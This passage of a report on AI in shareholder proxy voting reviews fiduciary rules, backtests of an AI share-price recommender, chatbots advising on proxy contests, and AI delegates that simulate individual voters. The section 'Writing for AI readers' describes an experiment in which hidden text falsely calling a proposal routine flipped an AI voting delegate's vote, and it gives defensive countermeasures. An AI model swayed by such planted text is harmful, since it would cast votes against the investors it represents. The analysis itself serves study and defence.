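| Vendor's AI recommends, staff vote | Manager | Facts behind the votes, vendor's competence and conflicts | Voting policy, own conflicts, how clients can see its votes |
| Manager's own AI recommends, staff vote | Manager | Facts behind the votes, its own system | The same |
| AI submits ballots for the manager | Manager | The same, with checks before ballots go out | The same, and probably the automation |
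| AI votes shares that a person owns directly | No manager; perhaps the vendor | n/a | n/a |

In the last row, the vendor might owe the investor a duty if the law treats it as an investment adviser. Otherwise, the investor would rely on the contract and ordinary consumer law.

An AI recommender raises few new legal problems as long as a person studies its advice. The manager needs reasonable grounds to believe that the facts are right, so it should know which documents the system reads and how often the system misreads them. The SEC asks for an investigation "reasonably designed" to prevent material errors, so a careful manager can meet that standard and still cast a mistaken vote.

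Letting AI submit the ballots is harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports Daly's view that such systems shouldn't replace human judgement. Daly also wants someone to review an AI's output. But SEC officials' speeches have no legal force, and the SEC has never required a person to look at every ballot. In its 2019 guidance, it suggested that managers check a sample of the votes a platform has filled in, and look more closely at contested matters and those their policy doesn't cover.

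Random sampling works well for common errors. If an AI system misapplies the manager's policy on 2% of ballots, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But a sample would probably miss a serious error on a single merger. A manager following the 2019 guidance could therefore let the AI submit routine ballots, check a sample of them, and send every merger and contested election to its staff. To follow the 2020 supplement, it would also have the AI reconsider a ballot when the company publishes new information before the voting deadline.

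No US rule specifically requires managers to tell clients that AI decides their votes. The 2020 supplement calls only for managers to consider disclosing automated voting. But a manager whose AI casts nearly all its votes without human review would find it hard to argue that clients don't need to know. A 2024 EU regulation requires firms that rate companies on environmental and social matters to disclose how much they use AI, and Iwasaki argues that the same principle should apply to proxy advice.

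Managers must also keep voting records so that the SEC can check their compliance, as Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* notes. The requirement dates from 2003 and doesn't mention prompts or model versions. A manager that kept only the final vote might be unable to show later why its system chose it.

The 2003 rule could make AI attractive for conflicted votes, because a system that applies a fixed policy leaves the manager little discretion at the moment of voting, as the rule's early readers recommended. But the manager still picks the model and writes the prompt, and either choice can bias the results. If regulators announced that an AI's recommendation removes a conflict, they would repeat the approach of the 2004 letters with a tool that the conflicted manager can adjust.

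A fund's board could consent to an AI delegate that guesses how each investor would vote, since the manager's client is the fund and not the individual investor. Daly supports giving investors a choice as long as they get enough options and clear disclosure of how votes would be cast under each one. A fund can disclose this more easily for a written policy than for a delegate whose vote nobody knows until it has read the ballot.

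These duties apply to each manager separately. Suppose 200 managers use the same AI model and it misreads a clause in a merger agreement. Each manager could show that it had tested the system, sampled its votes and disclosed its use, so perhaps none would have breached its duty, even if their combined votes decided the merger. The executive order's idea of treating an advisor's clients as a group comes closest to addressing this. But a legal group normally requires an agreement to act together, and managers that merely used the same model wouldn't have one.

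## AI recommendations tested on past corporate ballots

A manager that has to check its AI system can start by running it on old ballots. Two tests of this kind came out in April 2026. In one, researchers trained a statistical model to favour whichever result would raise the share price. In the other, a communications firm asked four chatbots to act as proxy advisors in contested votes. Both differ from the work of Lee and Souther, who checked whether a model could apply ISS's written guidelines.

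### A model that votes for the higher share price

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that works from about a dozen facts. The model is not a chatbot and never reads a proposal. Two of the facts are whether a shareholder or management sponsored the proposal and which of seven topics it belongs to. The rest describe the company, including its size, debt, profitability, dividend, recent share return and ratings on environmental, social and governance matters.

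From these facts the model predicts the company's abnormal return over three days, from the day before the vote to the day after. It makes one prediction for the proposal passing and another for it failing, and recommends a vote in favour if

$$\hat R(\text{pass})>\hat R(\text{fail})$$

Otherwise it recommends a vote against.

Three machine-learning methods make the first round of predictions: two that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. Each was trained separately on proposals that had passed and proposals that had failed, starting with votes from 2007 to 2014, and was retrained each year as new votes came in. A final stage was then trained on their predictions for 2015 to 2019 to find the best way to combine them. Bakker and colleagues tested the whole system on votes from 2020 to 2024, and it was never trained on votes later than the ones it was predicting.

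Suppose a shareholder proposes that a mid-sized company appoint an independent chair. The three methods predict abnormal returns of 0.9%, 0.3% and 0.6% if the proposal passes, and −0.4%, −0.1% and 0.2% if it fails. The final stage combines these into 0.6% and −0.1%, so the model recommends voting for the proposal. Shareholders reject it with 48% in favour, and the three-day abnormal return is −0.5%. This one case can't show that the model was right, because nobody can know how the price would have moved if the proposal had passed. The test compares average returns between votes whose results matched the model's recommendations and votes, like this one, whose results didn't.

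It uses only fairly close votes, because a result moves the share price only if it surprises traders. If passing would make the company worth $d$ more than failing, and traders put the chance of passing at $q$, the price should rise by $(1-q)d$ when the proposal passes and fall by $qd$ when it fails. If $d$ is 2% and the odds are even, the price should rise or fall by 1%. If traders are 95% sure the proposal will pass, the price should rise by only 0.1% when it does, which is too little to distinguish from the share's ordinary movements.

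### The one-point gap

| Distance from the passing threshold | Votes | Average return when the result matched the model | Average return when it didn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.19% | −0.56% | 0.76 |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | 0.15% | −0.78% | 0.93 |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.03% | −0.94% | 0.97 |
| Within 3.8 points | 296 | 0.23% | −0.94% | 1.17 |
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | 0.66% | −0.86% | 1.51 |
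| Within 20 points, adjusted | 2,053 | −0.11% | −0.43% | 0.47 |

The gap in the last row adjusts for company characteristics, year and topic, so it may not equal the difference between the two averages. The mean of the six gaps is 0.97 points. Most of it comes from losses when the result went against the model, since the gains when the result matched are too small to distinguish from zero. The 181 closest votes appear in all six rows, so the rows are not six separate confirmations.

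Bakker and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only whether matching the model was better and so make it easier for a result to reach significance. The gaps in the first five rows are 2.4 to 2.7 times their standard errors and would also be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, but the gap in the largest sample is only 1.5 times its standard error and would not be.

Using the same method, Bakker and colleagues found no evidence that ISS or Glass Lewis improved returns. When they considered the model and an advisor together, a result that matched the model was worth about 1 point more than one that matched ISS, and 0.89 points more than one that matched Glass Lewis. The margin over Glass Lewis is less certain, and in the 816-vote sample it is smaller than its standard error. The finding about ISS agrees with Iliev and Lowry's earlier work on close votes, but a modest benefit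 from its advice remains possible, because the gain from matching ISS in the 816-vote sample could plausibly be between about −1.0 and 0.4 points.

Like Iliev and Lowry, Bakker and colleagues had to use inferred advisor recommendations. They took them from *Imputing Proxy Advisor Recommendations*, in which Zytnick (2025) estimated how often each investor follows each advisor and then worked backwards from the investors' votes. For example, suppose ISS is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, and a fund that follows it 95% of the time votes against. The chance that ISS opposed the proposal is then 95%. If a second such fund independently votes the same way, the chance rises to 99.7%. Few fund families follow Glass Lewis closely, so its recommendations are probably harder to infer. Wrong inferences would make an advisor's advice look less useful than it was.

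Adding the advisors' recommendations as inputs didn't improve the model, and adding Glass Lewis's made it worse. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the recommendations added noise, which the model fitted as if it were a pattern. The model had only about 2,200 close votes from before 2020 to learn from. If one extra input can make it worse, the choice of the original inputs must matter a good deal too.

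### Why the gap may not measure good voting

Bakker and colleagues write that the model supported 22% of all proposals, 12% of those from shareholders and 23% of those from management. These rates can't all be right, because shareholders sponsored about 43% of the proposals, which would make the overall rate 18%. The 23% is probably a slip, since their table of support rates gives 29% for management proposals, which does produce an overall rate of 22%.

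The model's high rate of opposition causes a more serious problem. Shareholders passed 87% of the management proposals in this sample but only 16% of the shareholder proposals. Bakker and colleagues' figures imply that management proposals made up about 79% of the results that went against the model, but only 37% of those that matched it. The comparison is therefore partly between management proposals that passed and shareholder proposals that failed. A management proposal usually comes close to losing only when investors are unhappy with the company, and such companies may have had poor returns anyway. The adjusted estimate, which is the smallest of the six, allows for some of these differences. A simple check would be whether the model beats a rule that opposes every proposal.

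Very close votes should remove this problem if chance decides which proposals pass, but Bach and Metzger (2019) concluded in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* that researchers can't routinely treat such votes as random. They found that management wins a disproportionate number of close votes on shareholder proposals, and found similar patterns in director elections and say-on-pay votes. A CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) post reports that 896 management proposals passed by less than five percentage points and only 213 failed by less than five.

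Bakker and colleagues tested for an imbalance of this kind and found none, but their test pooled both types of proposal, so two opposite imbalances could have cancelled out. For example, if 60 shareholder proposals narrowly failed and 40 narrowly passed, and the numbers were reversed for management proposals, the pooled count would be 100 on each side. Yet management would have sponsored 60% of the narrow passes and 40% of the narrow failures. Since the model opposed most proposals, a narrow pass usually counted against it.

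Some further checks support the result. The average gap rose to about 1.2 points when Bakker and colleagues left out meetings where one close vote matched the model and another didn't. Because shareholders can't know in advance which votes will be close, they also repeated the test on votes that were predicted to be close. The gaps were smaller, 0.4 to 1.4 points, and the adjusted gap was no longer significant. In the year after the vote, sales grew about 6 points faster at companies where the result had matched the model, and profit margins improved too. Among the closest votes with the largest predicted effects, the gap in returns reached 13 points after 180 trading days. It is hard to believe that a single vote on, say, the right to call special meetings had so large an effect, which suggests that the two groups of companies differed in other ways.

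Even a sound result would apply to few ballots. Of more than 200,000 proposals, only 4,270 were close, counting any with between 30% and 70% support. The returns also followed from the result of each vote, not from how any one investor voted.

A three-day return is a narrow objective. It shows what traders expect a decision to be worth, and they may misjudge a change whose effects take years to appear. It also leaves out any social goals investors have. Bakker and colleagues accept these limits and describe the recommendations as a benchmark for measuring what other goals cost, rather than as a guide to how people should vote.

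The model also has no inputs that distinguish a good proposal from a bad one of the same type. If nine directors stood for election at one company, the inputs would be the same for all nine, and so would the recommendations. Following its recommendations in the contested director elections would have changed 67% of the results from election to rejection. A board that lost most of its members at once would face problems that models of single votes don't account for.

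### Four chatbots in contested elections

Chatbots read the arguments in a contest before recommending how to vote. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on 49 proxy contests that shareholders decided by vote between 2023 and 2025. Most proxy contests are over board seats, but the sample could also include campaigns against a transaction. The prompt told each chatbot to act as an analyst advising investors before the vote, and to recommend management, the activist or a split. The researchers gave every chatbot the same prompt on three days in winter 2026, which would produce 588 answers if none failed.

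| | Backed the company | Backed the activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| All four chatbots | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Actual results of the 49 contests | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Estin and colleagues conclude that AI would tilt contests towards activists, but much of the apparent tilt may come from the choice of contests. The chart's rows for ISS and Glass Lewis cover proxy fights in general over three years, whereas the chatbots judged only selected ones. The same chart also gives the advisors' figures for the selected contests. One advisor backed the company 50% of the time and the other 31%, and the chatbots fell between them at 37%. The four chatbots' separate figures average 33%, not 37%, which suggests that the researchers combined the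 repeated answers in some way before calculating the total.

Shareholders elected at least one of the activist's candidates in 41% of the contests, but that doesn't show who was right either, because the directors they preferred might not have run the company better.

Estin and colleagues work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies facing activists. Their research partner, Five Blocks, sells a service that monitors how AI models describe companies. Both firms stand to gain if boards believe that chatbots are inclined to vote against them but can be swayed by the right publicity. That interest is a reason to look closely at which comparison the researchers put first, though it doesn't make the answers they collected wrong.

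The chatbots may also have had access to the vote results. The prompt told them to use only information from before a date shortly ahead of the vote, but they didn't always do so, and a few answers mentioned that the result had confirmed the recommendation. If the chatbots had simply repeated the results, they would have backed the company about 59% of the time, so access to the results can't explain most of their answers. They might still have used later news in subtler ways, such as by blaming a board for losses that came after the vote.

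Nobody gave the chatbots a voting policy. Ervine (2026) points out in *Proxy Voting* that the results may best indicate what an individual shareholder would get by asking a chatbot. Ervine quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who argues that what matters is whether a system reflects its client's policy, and that "default settings produce default answers". A chatbot without a policy still has to weigh factors such as the share price, the directors' experience and the risk of disruption, so a user who asked only how to vote would adopt its priorities without choosing them. Estin and colleagues found that Claude often stressed the experience of the activist's candidates, while Gemini more often stressed avoiding disruption when it backed the company.

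### Chatbots that rely on ISS and Glass Lewis

Among the chatbots' answers that favoured a company, 71% cited support for its board from ISS or Glass Lewis, making this the most common reason. Among those that favoured the activist, 58% cited the advisors' support, second only to poor shareholder returns, at 73%. Nearly all of Claude's answers in favour of a company mentioned the advisors. An investor who replaced an advisor with a chatbot might therefore still be following the advisor, and asking all four chatbots wouldn't produce four independent opinions.

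However, a chatbot might choose a side on other grounds and then cite ISS to make its argument more convincing. Researchers could test this by removing every mention of the advisors' recommendations from the documents and asking again. If few answers changed, the recommendations had little influence on the chatbot's choices.

Chatbots will soon have less of this advice to repeat, because Glass Lewis is dropping its house recommendations. That will be a partial version of this test. The chatbots may analyse each contest more closely themselves, or give more weight to what the two sides publish.

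### Different answers to the same question

In 38% of the contests, a chatbot given the same prompt on each of the three days changed its recommendation at least once. If that figure describes a typical chatbot, two of its answers from different days disagreed at least 25% of the time, because when three answers aren't all the same, at least two of the three pairs differ. If the figure instead counts contests where any of the four chatbots changed its answer, each chatbot was more consistent than that.

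AI recommendations were somewhat more consistent in a larger test on politics. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. On a second run, the model recommended the same party in 85% of cases. A proxy contest has fewer options but much more material to read, and the chatbots in Estin and colleagues' test also used different sources from one run to the next.

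A manager could easily reduce some of this variation by running the chatbot several times and taking the majority answer. If a chatbot choosing between two options gives its usual answer 85% of the time, the majority of five runs would match that answer about 97% of the time. Repetition wouldn't correct a lasting slant, and it would help little in an evenly balanced contest, where the chatbot has no usual answer. In such a contest, disagreement between runs is a useful sign that a person should study the ballot.

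A manager with a conflict of interest could also keep asking the system until it gave the answer the manager wanted, so an auditor would need a record of every run as well as every prompt.

The share-price model doesn't have this problem, since once trained it always produces the same recommendation from the same facts. But it is consistent because it uses nothing from the proposal except its topic and sponsor.

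### Writing for AI readers

Press releases and automated copies of them made up 31% of the sources the chatbots cited. Filings with the SEC made up 10%, and leading business media 6%. The chatbots rarely cited the long slide presentations that both sides prepare for investors and proxy advisors. Some of these proportions may apply only to old contests. Campaign websites, for example, had usually gone offline by the time of the test.

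Estin and colleagues advise companies and activists to treat press releases as essential. They also suggest studying whether issuing more releases could "flood the zone" with material that chatbots rely on. Their data show which sources the chatbots cited, but not whether an extra press release would have changed any recommendation.

Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly steered voters with left-leaning views towards the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attributed this to the sources the models could access. Corporate votes could have a similar problem, because press releases are free to read and ISS's full reports are not.

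More direct evidence of manipulation comes from *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, an essay by a political scientist who tested two home-made systems. In the essay, a personal delegate opposed a proposal at Microsoft about human rights risks in AI. The author then added text, hidden from people but readable by the model, that falsely described the proposal as routine and widely supported, and the delegate switched to supporting it.

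The author built the second system to imitate ISS, and it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 shareholder proposals, a closer match than Lee and Souther's model achieved. But the sample is tiny, and small changes to the instructions noticeably affected the agreement rate. Most rewording of the proposals did not change its recommendations, but the system reversed its recommendation on a diversity report at Disney after the author added a visible section claiming that large investors considered the topic a priority. These are single cases, and the author notes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal. Still, they show that a false claim about other investors' support can change a model's vote.

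Companies already get advice on writing for AI models. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) suggests that they may need to refine their proxy statements to account for how AI models could read them. DFIN (2026), which sells filing services, recommends spelling out acronyms, using consistent terms and tagging financial data properly. These changes also help human readers, unlike testing drafts on a model until it approves one.

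In a contested election, both sides can afford to tailor their writing to AI agents, so their efforts may partly cancel out. On an ordinary ballot, the company writes almost the entire proxy statement, while the shareholder behind a proposal gets only a short supporting statement. So AI-targeted writing would probably help management most on ordinary ballots, which also get the least attention.

The essay recommends telling an AI voting agent to judge what a proposal requires and to discount claims about who supports it. A manager could also have software remove hidden text, and test whether the recommendation changes when the proposal is reworded neutrally. But proxy advisors' genuine recommendations are also claims about support, so an agent that ignored all such claims would lose some useful information along with the false claims.

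### How a deployed system would differ

Managers are unlikely to deploy either tested design unchanged. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a more typical design, which applies the client's written guidelines to the proxy statement and related filings. The guidelines give the system a goal, which the chatbots lacked, and it uses details from the filings that the share-price model did not.

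Relying on filings may also improve accuracy. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had four chatbots pick stocks. Outdated and invented information harmed the results, and the picks became more accurate when the chatbots worked from official filings. Choosing stocks differs from voting, but a voting agent would be just as exposed to old or false information.

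Estin and colleagues argue that their results are also relevant to large managers, because in-house systems will probably run on the same underlying models. That is a fair reason to study how the models vote, but Lee and Souther found that detailed guidelines can make different models' votes much more alike.

Both April tests also focus on hard cases. Bakker and colleagues used proposals with between 30% and 70% support, and Estin and colleagues used contested votes. Managers are most likely to leave hard votes to their staff and routine votes to AI, but neither test covers routine votes.

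A manager could learn more by running its own system alongside its staff for a season. If the system records its recommendations before each meeting, the results can't influence them. The manager could run every ballot several times, add a one-sided press release to a random half of the runs, and count how often the recommendation changes.

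## AI delegates tested as stand-ins for individual voters

An AI delegate should find the vote that a particular investor would cast, even if that investor is in the minority, whereas an AI recommender should find the better vote. Fulay and colleagues proposed such delegates for fund investors but didn't test them on any investors. The available evidence comes from opinion surveys, national elections, blockchain organisations and a Swiss city's budget.

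### How a fund would turn predictions into votes

In Fulay and colleagues' formula, a fund adds up its investors' estimated chances of supporting a proposal, each weighted by the investor's share of the fund's money. For three investors who own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, with estimated chances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the sum is 0.625. If the fund holds 100,000 shares in the company and splits its votes in proportion, it casts 62,500 for the proposal and 37,500 against. If it votes as a bloc, it casts all 100,000 in favour.

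If the model had misjudged the largest investor, whose real chance of support was 0.6, the sum should have been 0.49. The mistake would have moved 13,500 votes to the wrong side under proportional voting and all 100,000 under bloc voting. Proportional voting therefore limits the damage from a bad estimate and also records the minority's view, but it gives the fund less influence. When a fund's investors split 51 to 49, it adds only 2,000 votes to the winning margin, compared with 100,000 under bloc voting.

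Summing probabilities also works only if they are realistic. If 100,000 investors with equal stakes each have a 40% chance of supporting a proposal, the formula correctly gives 40% support, whereas rounding each investor to a yes or no gives zero. But if a model is nearly certain how every investor will vote, summing its probabilities gives almost the same result as rounding them.

### Predicting one person's answers

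Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of how much a model needs to know about someone, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions. The researchers removed questions that largely repeated something in the interview.

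| What the prediction used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

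Using demographic facts raised accuracy only about one percentage point above always guessing the most common answer. A fund that built delegates from the age and address in its customer files would probably learn little about how individual customers want to vote. Interviews in which people described themselves helped much more, and they may not need to last two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics.

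The other rows should be read against the last one, because a delegate can't be expected to match answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But dividing a delegate's accuracy by the figure in that row makes the delegate look better. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was 85% of people's own consistency. On the same scale, the 72.8% in the table would be about 92%, though the delegate would still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

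Interviews didn't improve predictions of choices that involved real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, no version of Claude predicted people's choices more accurately than guessing the average choice for each game. The simulated people also made choices closer to the most profitable ones than real people did. Many shareholder proposals require investors to weigh their own returns against someone else's interests, so a delegate could know an investor's opinions well and still misjudge how much money the investor would give up to act on them.

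AI delegates can also learn from a voter's past choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers repeatedly chose between two policies drawn at random from 67 in the main candidates' programmes. Language models learned from some of these choices and predicted the rest. They did better than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers would always pick the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing volunteers the other candidate's. That rule resembles a fund's menu of voting policies, where an investor must accept everything in the policy they pick. The result supports the idea that a delegate can represent people more precisely than a menu. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might outperform the rule by more.

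Gudiño-Rosero also found that a random sample of volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences when a model filled in the choices they hadn't made. A fund could use the same method without giving anyone a delegate. It could ask a few thousand investors about some of the season's proposals, let a model estimate their views on the rest, and use the totals to guide its house policy.

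None of these people were voting on company ballots. The nearest evidence is Zytnick's finding that individual shareholders vote very consistently on social and environmental proposals, which suggests that their past votes would help a delegate. Zytnick's data also suggest a direct test. Some fund customers also hold shares directly, so a broker could build delegates for them and compare the delegates' choices with the customers' actual votes.

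### Errors that fall on one group

A delegate can be accurate on average and still serve some investors badly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, even for simulations that used extensive data about each person. In the Brazilian study, the models predicted the choices of liberal and better-educated volunteers more accurately.

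Richer information seems to narrow such gaps. In the study by Park and colleagues, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups when Claude had only demographics, and by 5.2 points when it had interviews and survey answers. People's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so most of the remaining gap may reflect how settled their opinions were. Gaps by gender were under one point. The simulations still made people look more ideological than they were. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in reality, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the richest ones.

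For a vote count, the direction of the delegates' errors matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a fund has 100,000 investors with equal stakes, 52% of them support a proposal, and their delegates predict their votes correctly 85% of the time. If mistakes are equally likely among supporters and opponents, predicted support is 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15, or 51.4%, which is still a majority. If the delegates are just as accurate but every mistake turns a supporter into an opponent, predicted support is 37%.

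Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found harmful errors in language models' predictions of individual votes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B short profiles of American respondents to election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020, covering race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked which presidential candidate each person had voted for. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. But Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. In all three elections, Claude predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the actual gap.

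Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, which left almost no random variation to average out. Because the formula uses probabilities, a natural alternative is to replace each yes or no with the share of runs that produced it, but this changed no group's result by more than 1.5 points for either model.

Leaving facts out of the profile did sometimes help. Removing gender cut Claude's largest error for men or women from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9. But removing race moved its estimate for Black voters from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. An instruction to avoid under-representing people's racial or ethnic communities raised the error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the survey had only 89 of them. A fund couldn't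 tell in advance which facts or instructions would make its delegates fairer, so it would have to compare their predictions with real votes for each group.

These profiles were thin, and the tests by Park and colleagues suggest that interviews would reduce the problem. But a fund is most likely to rely on thin profiles for investors who never respond, and it would also have the fewest real votes from those investors to check the delegate's votes against.

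### Predicting an informed choice

Fulay and colleagues hope that later models could predict both how an investor would vote today and how they would vote after studying the question properly. They link the second prediction to "extrapolated volition", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI system acts on the choices people would make if they knew more and reasoned better. The two predictions can conflict. An investor might oppose a merger because the price looks low, but support it after learning that no other buyer exists.

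Deliberative polls offer a rare way to check predictions of what people would choose if they were well informed. In such a poll, a representative group of people answers questions, receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers again. In 2019, 526 US voters took part in one called America in One Room. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five language models play these voters, using 13 facts about each voter, and gave the models the same briefing the voters received.

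After the event, people's hostility towards supporters of the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In GPT-5.1's simulation, it rose by 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 got the direction right but made the change five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek V3 barely changed its answers. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which are closer to a company ballot, but its answers still moved in the opposite direction from people's on 12 of 47. The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the people also talked with one another and the models only read.

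In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated discussion as well as individual citizens. They used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and created 498 simulated citizens from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after the final discussions. Among the simulated citizens, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models. Reading both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, and after three rounds of debate all six had a majority for stopping construction. Simulated citizens who never saw anyone else's arguments ended with similar views.

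A fund that had relied on these simulations to learn its investors' informed view would have voted the wrong way. All six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so they had the relevant information but didn't use it when simulating citizens. Jang and colleagues got closer to the real result by giving the models each respondent's first answer, but mostly because the models then kept that answer, which means the method was predicting investors' present choice rather than their informed view.

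Both tests used demographic profiles, and delegates that had interviewed their investors might do better. An investor assembly would be a good place to test this. The fund could record each delegate's prediction of its member's final vote before the assembly met, then compare it with the actual vote. Until a delegate has passed such a test, there is little basis for letting it override an investor's stated wishes.

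### Why agreeing with the winner is a poor test

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test on real governance votes, judged an AI agent by how often it picked the winning side. The agent chose one option on each of 3,383 past proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), blockchain-based bodies whose token holders vote on their decisions. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and looked at the proposal, the online discussion, the votes so far, market data and similar past proposals before choosing.

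Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average voter who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could serve as a substitute for an average voter. The agreement varied widely, however:

| Type of proposal | Number | Voters agreed with the result | Agent agreed with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
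| Yes-or-no, doesn't call for a change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, doesn't call for a change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

About three-quarters of the proposals were yes-or-no votes on a change. In at least three-quarters of all the votes, the winning option got 98% or more of the voting power, so an agent can score well without any judgement. For example, if 90 of 100 proposals pass almost unanimously and five of the other ten pass narrowly, an agent that approves everything agrees with the result 95% of the time.

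On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent's agreement fell to 54%. Among those with a yes-or-no choice it was 58%, only a little better than a coin toss. The agent's lead over human voters also depends on how the results are averaged. When each row of the table is weighted by its number of proposals, voters agreed with the result 88% of the time, which cuts the agent's lead from 16 points to about 4. When weighted by voting power, the averages were almost equal, at 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for voters.

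In a second run, the agent saw neither the discussion nor the votes so far, and it still matched 91.7% of the results. It is therefore unlikely to have got its earlier score simply by copying the running count. The result fits a simpler explanation, that most of the results were easy to guess.

Even perfect agreement with results wouldn't show that the agent had represented anyone. The average voter in the study sided with the winner on 76.6% of yes-or-no proposals. For a token holder with that record, a delegate that always picked the winner would cast the wrong vote on the other 23.4%. A delegate that picked the winner 92.5% of the time would match the holder's votes on between 69% and 84% of proposals, depending on how many of its misses were on proposals where the holder also voted against the winner.

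The agent also did not represent any particular person. Its instructions were to choose whatever would most increase the organisation's long-term growth. Its success at this is hard to see, since the token's price rose after roughly half of the decisions it endorsed, about as often as it did after the decisions voters actually made. In contested votes, its choice matched that of 67% of voters on average, but only 45% of the voting power, so it tended to side with the many small holders against the few large ones.

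DAO records would allow a much better test, because most DAO votes are public. Researchers could build a delegate from a token holder's earlier votes and comments, hide the later votes, and see how many it predicts correctly. They should report separately on the proposals where the holder voted against the winning side, since a delegate that always sides with the majority would get those wrong.

### Standing in for people who don't vote

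Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) asked whether delegates could correct the result of a vote with low turnout, in a study published in *EPJ Data Science* as *Generative AI voting* (2026). Its main case is a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where 1,703 residents decided how to spend part of the city's budget. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Surveys recorded the backgrounds, political interests and project preferences of 505 voters, and six language models used the answers to fill in ballots for them. The study also covers a survey vote on five projects and the same three US elections that Qi and colleagues later examined.

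The models reproduced individual ballots poorly when there were many options. Majumdar and colleagues counted how often the delegate shared a voter's preference between two options. It did so for 84.5% of pairs in US elections with two candidates, 28% with the five projects and under 6% with the 33. The projects chosen by the delegates' votes matched those chosen by the voters' much more closely, but how closely depended on the rule for picking winners.

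The utilitarian greedy rule funds projects in order of votes received until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six want a project that costs 80, and the other four want one that costs 30. The greedy rule funds the larger project, which leaves too little for the smaller one. Under equal shares, each voter has 10, so the six can't afford their project with 60, but the four can afford theirs with 40. If a delegate misreads one of those four, the other three can still pay the full 30, so the same project is funded.

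In Aarau, the projects that won under the delegates' votes were on average 69.9% consistent with those that won under the voters' own, using equal shares and Phragmén's rule, a similar proportional method. Majumdar and colleagues report that this was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes the two lists of winners overlap more, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

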